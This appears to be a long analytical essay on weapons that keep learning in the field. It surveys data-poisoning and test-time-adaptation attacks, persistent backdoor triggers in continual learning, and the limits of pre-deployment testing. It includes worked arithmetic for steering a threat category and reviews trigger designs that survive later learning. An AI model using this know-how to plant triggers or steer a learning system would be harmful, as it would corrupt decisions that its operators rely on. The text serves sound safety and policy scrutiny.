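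The gun then uses its revised category to choose targets. What it fires at depends on who is flying that day, and its shots determine what it can record. If it holds fire at a suspicious craft, it can record whether the craft attacks the base or sprays a field. If it shoots the craft down, nobody finds out what the craft would have done. The gun is therefore more likely to collect evidence that it was wrong to hold fire than evidence that it was wrong to shoot. People could inspect the wreckage, but the software gets no correction unless someone enters one. If the system counted "no attack followed" as success, it would record nearly every crop-sprayer it wrongly destroyed as a success.

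### Three routes to an unintended category

The system can learn something false without anyone interfering, because when it has few attacks to learn from, some features will match them by chance. Suppose it records 1,000 yes-or-no features each night, all unrelated to attacks and each as likely to be present as absent, and compares five nights with attacks to five without. The probability that a given feature is present on every attack night and absent on every other night is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one useless feature will look like a perfect sign of attack. With twice as many nights, the expected number drops to about 0.001. This kind of error is therefore most likely when a new enemy drone has just appeared, which is also when rapid learning seems most valuable.

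More data will not remove every misleading correlation, because some have a lasting common cause. Attackers with light drones may prefer calm nights, and so may farmers, since wind carries the spray away. A system at one base could therefore keep finding a real correlation between crop-sprayers and attackers, but this would not justify shooting at a crop-sprayer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* similarly warns that repeatedly tuning a weapon to one narrow setting, such as temperate Europe, can make it worse in other environments, including some that its training data covered. Field learning at a single base is repeated tuning to a very narrow setting, so the same argument should apply, perhaps more strongly.

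A small initial error can start a feedback loop. If the gun shoots down a courier drone by mistake and records it as a confirmed threat, the next courier drone will more closely resemble a confirmed threat. People's reactions can strengthen the loop. Courier pilots who hear about the shooting may fly lower or take a roundabout route, which looks evasive. Allied troops may send patrols to where the gun has been firing, and those patrols will report more sightings there simply because they are present. If two guns share data and each treats the other's shots as evidence, they can reinforce each other's mistakes. Feedback can also shrink a threat category, because a hostile drone that the system ignores adds nothing to the stored examples of threats unless the damage it does gets into the records.

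An opponent could deliberately distort what the system learns by feeding it misleading data, which is called data poisoning. The opponent could try to make the gun ignore the opponent's drones, or make it fire at so many harmless objects that the commander switches it off. Neither requires access to the software. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish between permission to rewrite a system's stored data and permission to add to it, and their attacker can only add to it. Anyone who can fly something past the air base's sensors can add data in the same way.

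The effects of data poisoning outlast those of an ordinary decoy, because poisoning can also alter the system's later decisions. Kapusta and colleagues list data poisoning "during training" separately from deceptive inputs "at runtime". The two overlap in a system that learns in the field, because any input it receives in use may become training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive weapon observes, creating weaknesses in how it adapts. The article also notes that the drones recently reported to have attacked without human approval in Ukraine do not adapt to battlefield data, so it offers no example of a poisoned weapon.

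### A threat category in one dimension

A simple model gives an idea of how many observations it would take to move a category. Suppose one number, x, summarizes what the sensors record about each object. Known hostile drones have an average reading of 0, and crop-sprayers have a reading of 4. The system treats an object as a threat if its reading is within 1 of the category's centre, c:

|x − c| ≤ 1

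The system learns only from objects that it accepts as threats, and each of these moves the centre 1% of the way towards itself:

new c = c + 0.01(x − c)

An accepted object moves the centre furthest, by 0.01, when it lies right at the edge, where x = c + 1. Another object at the new edge moves it by 0.01 again, so after i such observations the centre has moved by i/100. Three hundred observations, all of which pass the system's own test, move it by 3. The category then runs from 2 to 4, so the gun fires at crop-sprayers but not at the typical hostile drone, whose reading of 0 fell outside the category soon after the hundredth observation.

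The result changes if the centre is the average of everything the system has ever accepted. Suppose it starts with 300 examples. The first new object at the edge moves the centre by 1/301, the second by 1/302, and so on, because each has to compete with a longer history. After i observations, the total shift D is

D = 1/301 + 1/302 + … + 1/(300 + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/300)

For D = 3, this requires i ≥ 300(e³ − 1), or about 5,700 observations.

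Comparing 300 observations with 5,700 exaggerates the benefit of a long memory, because the two systems start with different amounts of data. Moving the centre by 1% is equivalent to averaging over a fixed memory of 100 examples. With a fixed memory of 300 examples, the same shift would take 900 observations. If both systems start with the same amount of data, keeping the full history multiplies the number of observations needed for a shift of size D by (e^D − 1)/D. This is about 1.7 for a shift of 1, 6.4 for a shift of 3 and 29 for a shift of 5. A long memory therefore protects well against large shifts but poorly against small ones, and a small shift may be enough if civilian aircraft already resemble the enemy's.

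The model comes from computer security. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work by Nelson in 2005, and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006, on software that detects viruses and intrusions. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the exponential bound for a system that keeps its full history. Kloft and Laskov prove the same bound another way and show that the shift is exactly i/n for a system with a fixed memory of n examples. In their setting, the accepted region means "normal traffic", and the attacker wants it to include something malicious. In the air-base version, the region means "threat", but the arithmetic is the same. The arithmetic also holds in any number of dimensions, since the attacker's best strategy is to push along a straight line.

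These figures assume that the outsider supplies every new observation, knows exactly where the centre is, and can place each object precisely at the edge. They are therefore minimums, and a real opponent would probably need more observations to move the centre as far. Kloft and Laskov justify the assumption about knowledge by pointing out that an attacker can eavesdrop on the traffic the software learns from. This is less convincing for a gun, because an enemy cannot read its sensor records, although the enemy can watch what it shoots at.

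### How the result depends on the assumptions

How a fixed-memory system discards old data matters less than one might expect. Kloft and Laskov show that dropping a random example each time gives the same average shift. They also considered dropping the stored example most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 100 stored examples, the shift still grew linearly, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. With many dimensions, as a real threat category would have, this rule was even less secure than plain averaging.

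The timing of updates matters more, at least for a system with a full history. If it retrains T times, instead of after every observation, then by Nelson's formula the outsider needs at least

M = N[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

observations, where N is the number of initial examples. With 300 initial examples, a shift of 3 takes about 6,800 observations over thirty nightly updates and 76,500 over four weekly ones. Three updates could never achieve it, because each moves the centre by less than the acceptance radius, however much data the outsider supplies.

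Outsiders would rarely supply all the data. Suppose a fraction ν comes from the outsider and the rest from genuine hostile drones with an average reading of 0. When the centre is at D, an average observation pushes it outwards by ν/100 and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/100. These balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An outsider who supplies 5% of the observations cannot push the average position of the centre beyond about 0.05, even with unlimited time. A shift of 1 requires half the observations, and a shift of 3 requires three quarters. Kloft and Laskov rightly regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound.

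But the guarantee depends on an assumption they call "rather artificial", that the system keeps learning from genuine drones even after they fall outside its category. In practice there is a feedback loop, because the system rejects more genuine drones as the centre moves away, and the rejected ones no longer pull it back. Suppose genuine readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1. When the centre is at c, the system accepts a fraction (2 − c)/2 of them, and these lie c/2 behind the centre on average. The pull is therefore proportional to (1 − ν)c(2 − c)/4, where ν is the outsider's share of all observations. It is strongest at c = 1 and disappears at c = 2. An outsider needs only slightly more than a fifth of the observations to overcome it. With a quarter, shifting the centre by 3 takes about 2,300 observations in total, fewer than 600 of them from the outsider.

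Kloft and Laskov recover nearly all of the original guarantee by adding a safeguard. If the system starts to reject too many genuine observations, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The safeguard requires a way to establish which observations are genuine, which is the same label problem that arises at the air base.

The threat category also has a weakness that ordinary network traffic does not. On a computer network, the data that pulls the centre back comes from honest users, whom the attacker does not control, but at the air base it comes from genuine hostile drones, and the enemy decides how many of those to fly. If the enemy stopped using its old drones for a month, the aircraft it sends to shift the centre could supply nearly all the accepted observations, without any increase in their number.

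The figure of 300 could also be misleading because it depends on what a real system counts as an observation. If every object counts once and the gun shoots down each object that it accepts, the enemy could lose up to 300 aircraft in supplying 300 observations. If the software learns from every radar frame, a single flight could supply hundreds, although one craft cannot pull the centre beyond its own reading. Developers may choose what counts for convenience, without considering how it affects the difficulty of misleading the system.

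The model also describes only the movement of an existing category. A system that creates categories, as Liu and colleagues' program does, keeps the objects it rejects and can build a new class from them, at any distance from the old ones. An outsider could therefore create a threat category without moving an existing one across the gap, by supplying a cluster that passes the tests for size and compactness and arranging circumstances that lead the system to label it a threat. The acceptance radius does not prevent this, so protection depends on how the system labels the new class.

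### Faster adaptation and faster steering

In the one-dimensional model, the same formula describes how the system can be misled and how it responds to a real change, because the update rule does not depend on why an object was there. If the enemy gradually modifies its drones so that their readings move from 0 to 3, the centre can move by at most 0.01 per accepted drone, so the system needs at least 300 genuine observations to catch up, the same number that would mislead it.

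Changing the step size does not help to separate real adaptation from deliberate steering. If each observation moves the centre by 10% instead of 1%, both take 30 observations. At 0.1%, both take 3,000. Nelson notes that keeping a full history also makes the system less able to follow ordinary changes as data accumulates. Kloft and Laskov say that remembering everything defeats the main purpose of learning online. To respond to real changes and resist false ones, a system needs information that the readings do not contain, such as a person's judgement about who launched the aircraft.

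The case for adaptation rests on fast learning, but fast learning also makes the gun easier to mislead. Suppose five genuine hostile drones come within range of the air base each night. With a step of 1%, the gun needs at least sixty nights to follow a shift of 3, and by then the enemy may have changed its drones again. With a step of 10%, it could catch up in six nights, but thirty well-chosen flights could teach it to shoot at crop-sprayers.

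## What experiments show about steering a learning system from outside

The estimate that thirty well-chosen flights could teach a gun to shoot at crop-sprayers comes from arithmetic on a single number, but a real classifier has thousands or millions of parameters, and an opponent rarely knows where its boundaries lie. No one appears to have published an experiment on steering a weapon that learns in the field, so the evidence comes from civilian software, mostly image classifiers. The results vary widely. In one experiment, outsiders who supplied half of the inputs raised one model's error rate from 20% to 74%, but another's only from 16% to 19%.

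Some of this variation depends on what researchers allow the outsider to do. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how many stages of learning they can interfere with, how much they can change at each stage, and whether their changes push in one direction or only add noise. It analyzes a strong attacker who knows the model's current state and its data. For a weapon, it also matters whether the interference has to pass through a physical sensor. In most of these experiments it did not, because the researchers edited image files.

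The images usually came from the same few collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten and a hundred classes respectively, and ImageNet contains larger ones. Versions whose names end in "-C" add distortions such as blur to imitate conditions the model did not train on.

### Spoiling one stage of learning

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied models that learn new classes in stages without going back to the old data. Their attacker could alter the images for only one stage, could not see the model, and knew nothing about the other stages. The attacker left every label correct and only degraded the images, for instance by blurring them.

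In the main experiment, a model learned fifty of CIFAR-100's classes in its first stage and ten more in each of five further stages. The outsider degraded every image of five classes in the fourth stage, or 5% of all the training images. After the last stage, the model's accuracy over all hundred classes was 39.9%, compared with 48.8% without interference. Degrading all ten classes in that stage, and so twice as many images, lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 39.1%.

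Pawlak and colleagues designed the degraded images to give the model a shortcut. It could tell the five blurred classes from the five sharp ones by the blur, so it had less need to learn what the objects looked like. Accuracy also fell at other stages. On classes that the model learned later, from clean images, it dropped from 69.7% to 62.3%. When the researchers trained a model on all hundred classes at once, including the same degraded images, accuracy fell only on the classes from the degraded stage.

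The attack depended on the outsider being consistent, and did much less damage when a fifth of the images in the five classes stayed clean. It also depended on how the model protected its old knowledge. With another standard method, accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 31.8%, although that model had less accuracy to lose. Models that keep a store of old examples also resisted the attack. Liu and colleagues' drone-recognition program keeps such a store, so it should be less vulnerable. But the stored examples in Pawlak and colleagues' experiment were certain to be clean, which they call unrealistic.

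The outsider in this experiment made the model worse but did not choose which mistakes it would make. That might be enough for an enemy of the air base, but getting the gun to attack crop-sprayers would take much more control over the model's errors.

More worrying for the base, the problem did not show up in the test engineers would normally run after each stage, which uses some of the new images they had set aside. The outsider had degraded those images too, so the model's accuracy on them looked reasonable, while its accuracy on clean images was much lower. A gun that checked each night's learning against the same night's recordings would have the same weakness.

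### Models that adapt while in use

People supplied correct labels in Pawlak and colleagues' experiment, but nobody would do so for a gun that learned by itself. Test-time adaptation is closer to the gun's situation. In this method, a model trained in advance adjusts some of its parameters during use to fit the unlabelled inputs it receives, often by raising the confidence of its predictions. The list of classes stays fixed in test-time adaptation experiments, so they are evidence about shifting a category's boundary, not about creating a new category.

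Many of these models process images in batches and rescale their internal measurements by the average and spread of the batch, so the label one image gets depends partly on the other images. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to exploit this, as far as they knew. By supplying 5% of a batch, they could make a model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen ImageNet-C image more than 92% of the time, without altering that image. If the gun worked this way, other objects in the sky might cause it to classify a crop-sprayer as hostile.

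However, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker with unusual access, who knew the model's parameters just before each update and could read all the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Models that adapt to one image at a time avoid this risk, though they usually perform worse.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such assumptions had exaggerated the danger. Their attacker knew only the model's initial parameters, could not see anyone else's images, and had to act while the model was in use, but supplied half of all the inputs. The researchers modified Wu and colleagues' attack to fit these conditions and tested it on seven adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error rate of a simple method called TENT from 19.7% to 26.0%. The error rates of the other six rose by less than 1.5 percentage points.

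Su and colleagues then designed stronger attacks for the same conditions. The table gives error rates on other people's images under whichever tested attack did the most damage. TENT adapts a model by increasing its confidence in its own answers. ROID, a more cautious method, weights some inputs more than others and keeps mixing the model's original parameters back in.

| Images | Frozen model | TENT, no attack | TENT, attacked | ROID, no attack | ROID, attacked |
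|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.8% | 19.7% | 73.9% | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.2% | 60.3% | 92.1% | 29.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.1% | 63.5% | 78.0% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

In all three collections, ROID made fewer errors under attack than TENT made without one. The update rule therefore mattered more than whether the model was attacked. This is encouraging for advocates of bounded learning, because developers choose the update rule.

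The results also partly support adaptation. Even when half of its inputs were malicious, ROID made fewer errors than the frozen model in every collection. But Su and colleagues used the most severe level of distortion, and a frozen model would do better in conditions closer to its training. The overall error rate also counts all mistakes equally, although a commander would not consider shooting down a courier drone equivalent to confusing two kinds of hostile drone.

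Whether an enemy could supply half of the inputs depends on how much else flies in the area. If the sensors at the air base pick up 200 birds and civilian aircraft a day, the enemy would have to fly 200 objects a day to match them. On a quiet stretch of front where hardly anything else flies, the enemy might supply more than half without trying to.

Su and colleagues' attacker could see the model's answers to the malicious images, including the probability it gave to each class, and used them to keep a private copy of the model up to date. Without this information, their best attack on TENT produced an error rate of 63.0% instead of 73.9%. Against EATA, a sturdier method, the error rate was 23.8% instead of 45.2%, compared with 18.0% when there was no attack. The base's enemy would probably lack this information too, because someone watching the gun sees only whether it fires. The lower figures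 are therefore probably a better guide to what that enemy could achieve.

### A model that mislabels only marked objects

Attacks that cause general confusion are easy to notice. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, tried a subtler attack, meant to make the model give a chosen wrong label to images with a certain mark and treat everything else as usual. Their attacker knew the model's starting parameters, but not its adaptation method or what other people submitted.

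The experiments covered two kinds of mark and five methods of adaptation on three collections of images, and nobody had tampered with the model's original training. The model gave marked images the attacker's chosen label 67% to 97% of the time, and in most cases more than 80%, compared with less than 4% without the attack.

The overall mix of labels also stayed close to normal. Someone at the air base who watched only for a jump in the number of threats might notice nothing, even if the gun had stopped firing at any aircraft with a particular marking. Earlier attacks were easier to spot because they had usually pushed a whole class of images towards one label.

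The attack works only when the attacker's images and the marked images are in the same batch. It is therefore good evidence that inputs can distort a model's output for that batch, but weak evidence that the model would still follow the false rule a week later. For a gun, this could determine whether the enemy needs decoys in the air during a raid or can mislead the system beforehand.

These studies also show why a low success rate is not very reassuring, since it may mean only that nobody has yet designed an attack for the task. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, the attack that Su and colleagues had published succeeded less than 9% of the time in its original form, which was designed for a different purpose. Once Nguyen and Nguyen adapted it to the new goal, it succeeded between 21% and 78% of the time, and their own method usually did better still.

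Average success rates can also mislead because they hide differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that researchers usually pick targets at random and report the average, although some images are much easier to poison than others. They could predict which images were easier using only information about the clean model. An attack that works on 80% of random images might therefore almost never make the gun mistake an airliner for a small drone, but almost always succeed with a crop-sprayer that already looks like a small drone. Developers could look for these weak points in advance, as could an enemy with a copy of the model.

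### Hidden triggers and later learning

An attacker can also plant a backdoor before deployment. This is a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until a certain mark appears in its input, and then give an answer the attacker chose. Learning in the field might gradually erase such a rule. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning for a similar reason.

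Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that later learning sometimes disables a planted backdoor. They planted three well-known kinds of trigger in the first of five learning stages. In one series of tests, the triggers stopped working at the second, third and fourth stages. The model's attention had shifted from the trigger to the object, so it again classified images of dogs, for example, as dogs.

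This is compatible with Pawlak and colleagues' finding that poisoning does more harm to models that learn in stages. A trigger is one specific association, which later training can overwrite. Blurred images damaged the model's general ability to tell classes apart, which it needed in every later stage.

Guo and colleagues then built triggers that lasted. They noticed that later learning hardly changes some of the neurons (the small units that make up a network) that matter most to an earlier task. In one test, the weights of these stable neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over the following stages, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Triggers that relied on the stable neurons worked about 90% of the time on average, and at least 82% of the time in every combination of model, method and dataset in the main tests. The longest tests had ten stages of learning.

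The attacker had to alter the training code or control one whole stage of training to plant these triggers. A dishonest supplier, a saboteur at the developer's office, or the publisher of a ready-made model that the developer built on could do this, but someone flying drones past the air base could not. The finding shows that learning in the field cannot be relied on to remove a hidden rule that was already in the model when it arrived.

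Guo and colleagues also tested a physical trigger, an orange ball. They took 200 photographs of scenes containing the ball, and the compromised models gave the attacker's chosen label to 86% of them with one learning method and 82% with another. The ball's size and position varied between photographs, which the researchers think is why it worked somewhat less well than a mark added by computer.

### Harm without an opponent

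On CIFAR-100-C, adapting made the model less accurate even without an attack: TENT misclassified 60.3% of images, while the frozen model misclassified 46.2%. A feedback loop could explain this, because TENT learns from its own answers, so a confident mistake can make the next one more likely. Su and colleagues mention that test-time adaptation is prone to this "confirmation bias", but they did not investigate whether it caused this result.

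On CIFAR-10-C, the same method had cut errors from 43.8% to 19.7%. A tester who had tried it only on ten classes would have wrongly expected it to help with a hundred. For anyone trying to predict how a learning weapon will behave, this failure is in some ways more troubling than a successful attack, because it happened with a standard method and no attacker.

Some of the attacks even made the model more accurate. When half of the inputs came from an attacker using one of the older methods, TENT's error rate on CIFAR-100-C fell from 60.3% to 33.9%, well below that of the frozen model. Perhaps the altered images interrupted the loop, but nobody appears to have checked. Even someone who knew the model was under attack could not have safely predicted here whether it would get better or worse.

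Pawlak and colleagues described their experiment as an attack, but it is also relevant to accidents, because fog or a dirty lens could alter images as their outsider did. Suppose the gun learned to recognize ten new kinds of aircraft in a week, and five of them flew only on misty mornings. It might learn to recognize the mist. The experiment suggests that the coincidence would have to be nearly perfect, since much of the effect disappeared when a fifth of the images were clean. Such a coincidence is much more likely over a few days than over several months.

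All of these loops ran inside the software. The gun's shots would also affect what it could record, but in these experiments the model's answers never determined which images it received next. The argument that a gun could reinforce its own mistakes by acting on them has therefore not been tested directly.

### How far the results carry over to weapons

The experiments differ most in what the outsider needed, and some of those needs are much easier to meet in war than others.

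| Experiment | What the outsider needed | Nearest equivalent at the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues | Control over half of the images in one learning stage, with no view of the model | Making half of the new aircraft types look degraded for as long as the gun is learning them |
| Wu and colleagues | 5% of a batch, the current parameters, and sight of everyone else's inputs | An insider with live access to the gun's software |
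| Su and colleagues | Half of all inputs, the starting parameters, and the model's answers | A captured gun, a great many decoys, and a way to read the threat scores |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | The starting parameters, and inputs in the same batch as the marked ones | A captured gun, and decoys in the air at the right moment |
| Guo and colleagues | Control over the training code or one stage of training | A saboteur at the developer or a supplier |

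Armies capture one another's equipment, so an attacker could learn a weapon's starting parameters. A captured gun could reveal the parameters every gun of that model started with, though not what the others had learned since. The attackers in the experiments by Su and colleagues and by Nguyen and Nguyen have roughly this knowledge, which makes those experiments' assumptions about what an attacker knows more realistic for weapons than Wu and colleagues'.

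The experiments' assumptions about precision are less realistic. The attackers adjusted individual pixels by exact amounts, and the model received those pixels unaltered. An enemy who builds a decoy has to work with paint, shape and flight path, and the gun's sensors record the result from an unknown angle, through haze and with noise. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of hidden triggers for traffic signs, warns that triggers designed for image files are hard to use in the physical world and very sensitive to the environment. Physical marks also affect every system that detects them, and someone has to remove them afterwards.

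Physical deception is still possible. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack that poisoned the training data of lane-detection software for driving. Traffic cones placed in four real driving scenes then activated the hidden trigger from various angles and in different conditions. However, the poisoning happened before deployment, and the model did not keep learning on the road.

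The evidence for radar is thinner. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes simulated physical changes to objects, meant to fool software that identifies them in radar images. The changes worked 99.2% of the time when the attacker knew the radar's viewing angles, and 37.0% of the time when the attacker had worked from sample views 90 degrees apart. At the air base, the enemy partly controls the viewing angle, because it chooses the flight path and may know where the radars are.

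The software in that study was frozen, so the attacker deceived it without changing it. A gun that trained on its own labels could be deceived in the same way and then learn the resulting error. This is plausible, and the test-time adaptation experiments show something like it with image files. But none of the radar, road or camera tests described here combined a physical sensor with a model that was learning from what the sensor recorded.

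In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. They lasted only a handful of learning stages, or one pass through a collection of images. A war can last for years, and a patient enemy could spread small, consistent pushes over months, as in the model of the shifting centre. In 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed slow poisoning over many learning cycles as a subject for future research. The experiments also used collections in which somebody else had already defined each class. A gun that had to infer hostility from circumstances would give the enemy another way to mislead it, because the enemy could stage those circumstances without knowing the system's parameters.

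That last possibility is closest to learned threat categories, and it seems to be the least studied. There appears to be no public experiment in which a system formed a new class from what it encountered, decided by itself that the class was hostile, and faced an opponent trying to influence that decision. There also seems to be no public test of whether poisoning spreads between weapons that share what they learn.

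Critics of field learning can fairly conclude that an outsider may change a model's behaviour through its inputs alone, and that a model can get worse even in a benign environment. They cannot conclude that a few cheap decoys would redirect a gun, because the closest experiments required the attacker to supply half of the inputs or precisely control images in the same batch. Advocates of adaptation can point to update rules that withstood heavy interference, but only from attackers seeking general confusion. An enemy who wanted one particular mistake would have a narrower task, and ROID's 19.1% error rate is not evidence that such an enemy would fail.

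Armed forces may have tested some of this in secret, but the way they divide the work could still leave gaps. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a team that tests for break-ins might look for familiar software flaws without checking whether slightly altered inputs could mislead the model, while a safety board confirms that the machinery is reliable without considering deceptive inputs. Both groups could then approve the weapon without anyone having tried to teach it something false.

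## Whether tests before deployment can forecast a system that keeps changing

Armed forces could close the gap that Kapusta and colleagues describe by having a team try to teach the gun something false before anyone approves it. If the team failed and the gun then passed thousands of ordinary trials, the results would apply to the gun as it was on the test range. They would still apply after a month at the air base only under assumptions that are reasonable for a system that no longer changes but that fail when the gun learns in the field.

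### What a passed test allows testers to conclude

A gun that doesn't fail in 3,000 trials may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gun fails in at most about one case in a thousand. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

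The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the objects in the tests are a fair sample of those in the field, and that the gun stays the same. Testers can violate the independence assumption without noticing. If their 3,000 trials are radar frames from only 30 flights, they may have little more evidence than 30 trials would give, and 30 trials without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

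Suppose learning in the field changes the gun's decision on 2% of inputs. Some of these changes may be improvements, but the old tests don't show which, so a cautious tester has to count them all as failures. The updated gun can fail on an input only if the tested gun failed on it or the decision has changed since, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. If thirty nightly updates each changed the decision on a different 2% of inputs, the bound after a month would be 60.1%, and the original tests would be nearly useless.

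Testers can measure how much a gun has changed by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and counting the disagreements, even if they don't know the right answers. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions a similar technique called differential testing. But testers can't make this comparison before deployment, because the gun hasn't changed yet. Until then, the 2% figure is a guess about what the gun will encounter and what it will learn.

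A correct guess would hold only for the same mix of inputs, and an opponent can change the mix. If the enemy worked out which inputs had changed and flew enough matching aircraft to make up half of the gun's inputs, the bound would rise from 2.1% to about 50%. An enemy can also look for weak spots in a frozen gun, but those weak spots don't change after testing, so testers had a chance to find them. If the gun learns in the field, the enemy may influence where its weak spots are.

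Failure rates only partly describe how a machine-learning system will behave, even one that has stopped learning. The Department of Defense, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), tells test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Standard test plans sample conditions at intervals, on the assumption that performance varies smoothly in between. This works for an aircraft, partly because engineers know from physics that its behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where such abrupt changes occur in most machine-learning models, so standard plans tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are. For a system that keeps learning, regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work, and the department wants them to cover worst-case as well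 as average performance.

### Why effects are harder to forecast than behaviour

Suppose the tests are right that the gun detects 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct still depends on how many of the objects around it are hostile. The table shows this for 100,000 objects.

| | 1 in 1,000 is hostile | 1 in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
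| Hostile objects | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 990 |
| Harmless objects | 99,900 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 50% |

The last row gives the detector's precision, one of the measures that the Department of Defense manual requires in test strategies. On a test range where half of the objects were hostile, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. A commander who read that figure in a test report and then used the gun at a quiet base might expect one in a hundred alarms to be false, but ten in eleven would be.

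Precision is also an imperfect guide to harm. The two columns differ greatly in precision but have almost the same number of false alarms, because that number depends on how many harmless objects pass by. If the sensors pick up 200 birds and civilian aircraft a day, the gun will raise about two false alarms a day, however many attackers come. The harm from those alarms depends on which objects set them off. If 99 out of 100 harmless objects are birds and the gun never fires at birds, it could fire at every civilian aircraft it sees and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

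The harm from a wrong shot also depends on facts that the detector's test results do not include, such as what the aircraft was carrying and who was underneath it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that for military AI in general, technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

A gun that learns from its own alarms also changes its false-alarm rate. If one object in 1,000 is hostile, about 91% of the examples the gun adds to its threat category will be harmless, compared with half if one in 100 is hostile. An error in the traffic forecast therefore distorts the forecast of effects by misstating both which objects the gun will encounter and how learning from them will change its classifications.

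### Two hundred guns

The calculations so far are for one gun, but armed forces would probably buy many. If 200 guns learned separately at different bases, testers would have 200 different systems to assess after a month. Repeating the 3,000 trials on each gun would take 600,000 trials.

They could test a random sample instead. If they tested 51 of the 200 guns and found that none had learned anything unacceptable, they could be 95% confident that fewer than ten in the whole fleet had. That would be useful, but up to nine such guns might remain, and nobody would know which bases had them.

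Even guns with the same experience might differ. The Department of Defense manual warns testers that the same training data can produce different models in different training runs. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the research organization CNA, Ilachinski (2017) concluded that nobody can permanently certify an ability to learn, and that how often a system needs retesting depends on its history and missions. A single retesting schedule for the fleet would then test guns that encountered new drones every week too rarely, and those that encountered only gulls more often than necessary.

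If the guns shared their updates, testers would have only one learned system to check, but an error in it would reach every gun. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of learning to shoot at crop-sprayers in a given year, whether it controls one gun or all 200. If each gun learned separately, an average of two a year would go wrong, and the chance of at least one going wrong would be 87%. If they shared updates, there would be a 99% chance that none went wrong and a 1% chance that all 200 did. The average is the same, but a commander could withdraw two guns and still defend the bases, while withdrawing all 200 at once would leave every base exposed.

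Sharing data also dilutes the influence an opponent can gain through one base. If all 200 bases supplied equal amounts of data, one base would supply 0.5%, far less than the fifth that an outsider needed to drag the centre away in the one-dimensional model. In practice, bases under attack would record more hostile drones than the others, so most of the data for the shared category might come from the few bases where the enemy was most active. Dilution also does little to stop the system from creating a new category, since a compact cluster of recordings from one base may be enough.

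Testers could check a shared update at the one place it must pass through before it reaches the guns. But if a person had to approve each update, the guns would in effect be frozen systems that are updated often.

### What simulation, red teams and proofs can cover

Testers can still use the trial calculation if they count a whole simulated month at a base as one trial. They would let the gun learn throughout the month and then examine the gun that results. If none of 3,000 independently simulated months produced an unacceptable gun, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of such months would. This seems to be the best answer to Lundgren and Wood's argument. Testers who can sample the histories that produce the gun's rules don't need to list in advance every rule it might adopt, which nobody can do.

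It is hard to test a learning system on a fair sample of the histories it could have after deployment. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, and suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. There are far more possible histories, because each is a sequence of such conditions. If each of thirty nights could go in only ten ways, there would be 10^30 possible months. A sample can leave most of them out, but it has to contain the various kinds of month about as often as they will occur, and nobody knows how often an enemy will try something new.

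Simulated months also leave out events that nobody thought to include. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice. A simulator without fallen branches would be unlikely to reveal this change. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, accepts that armed forces need simulation because they cannot feasibly test every combat scenario live, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also calls for continuous checks of simulations, including statistical comparisons with physical tests. Checking a simulation of a learning gun this way would require comparing what the simulated and real guns had learned, which would take about as long as the real gun's learning.

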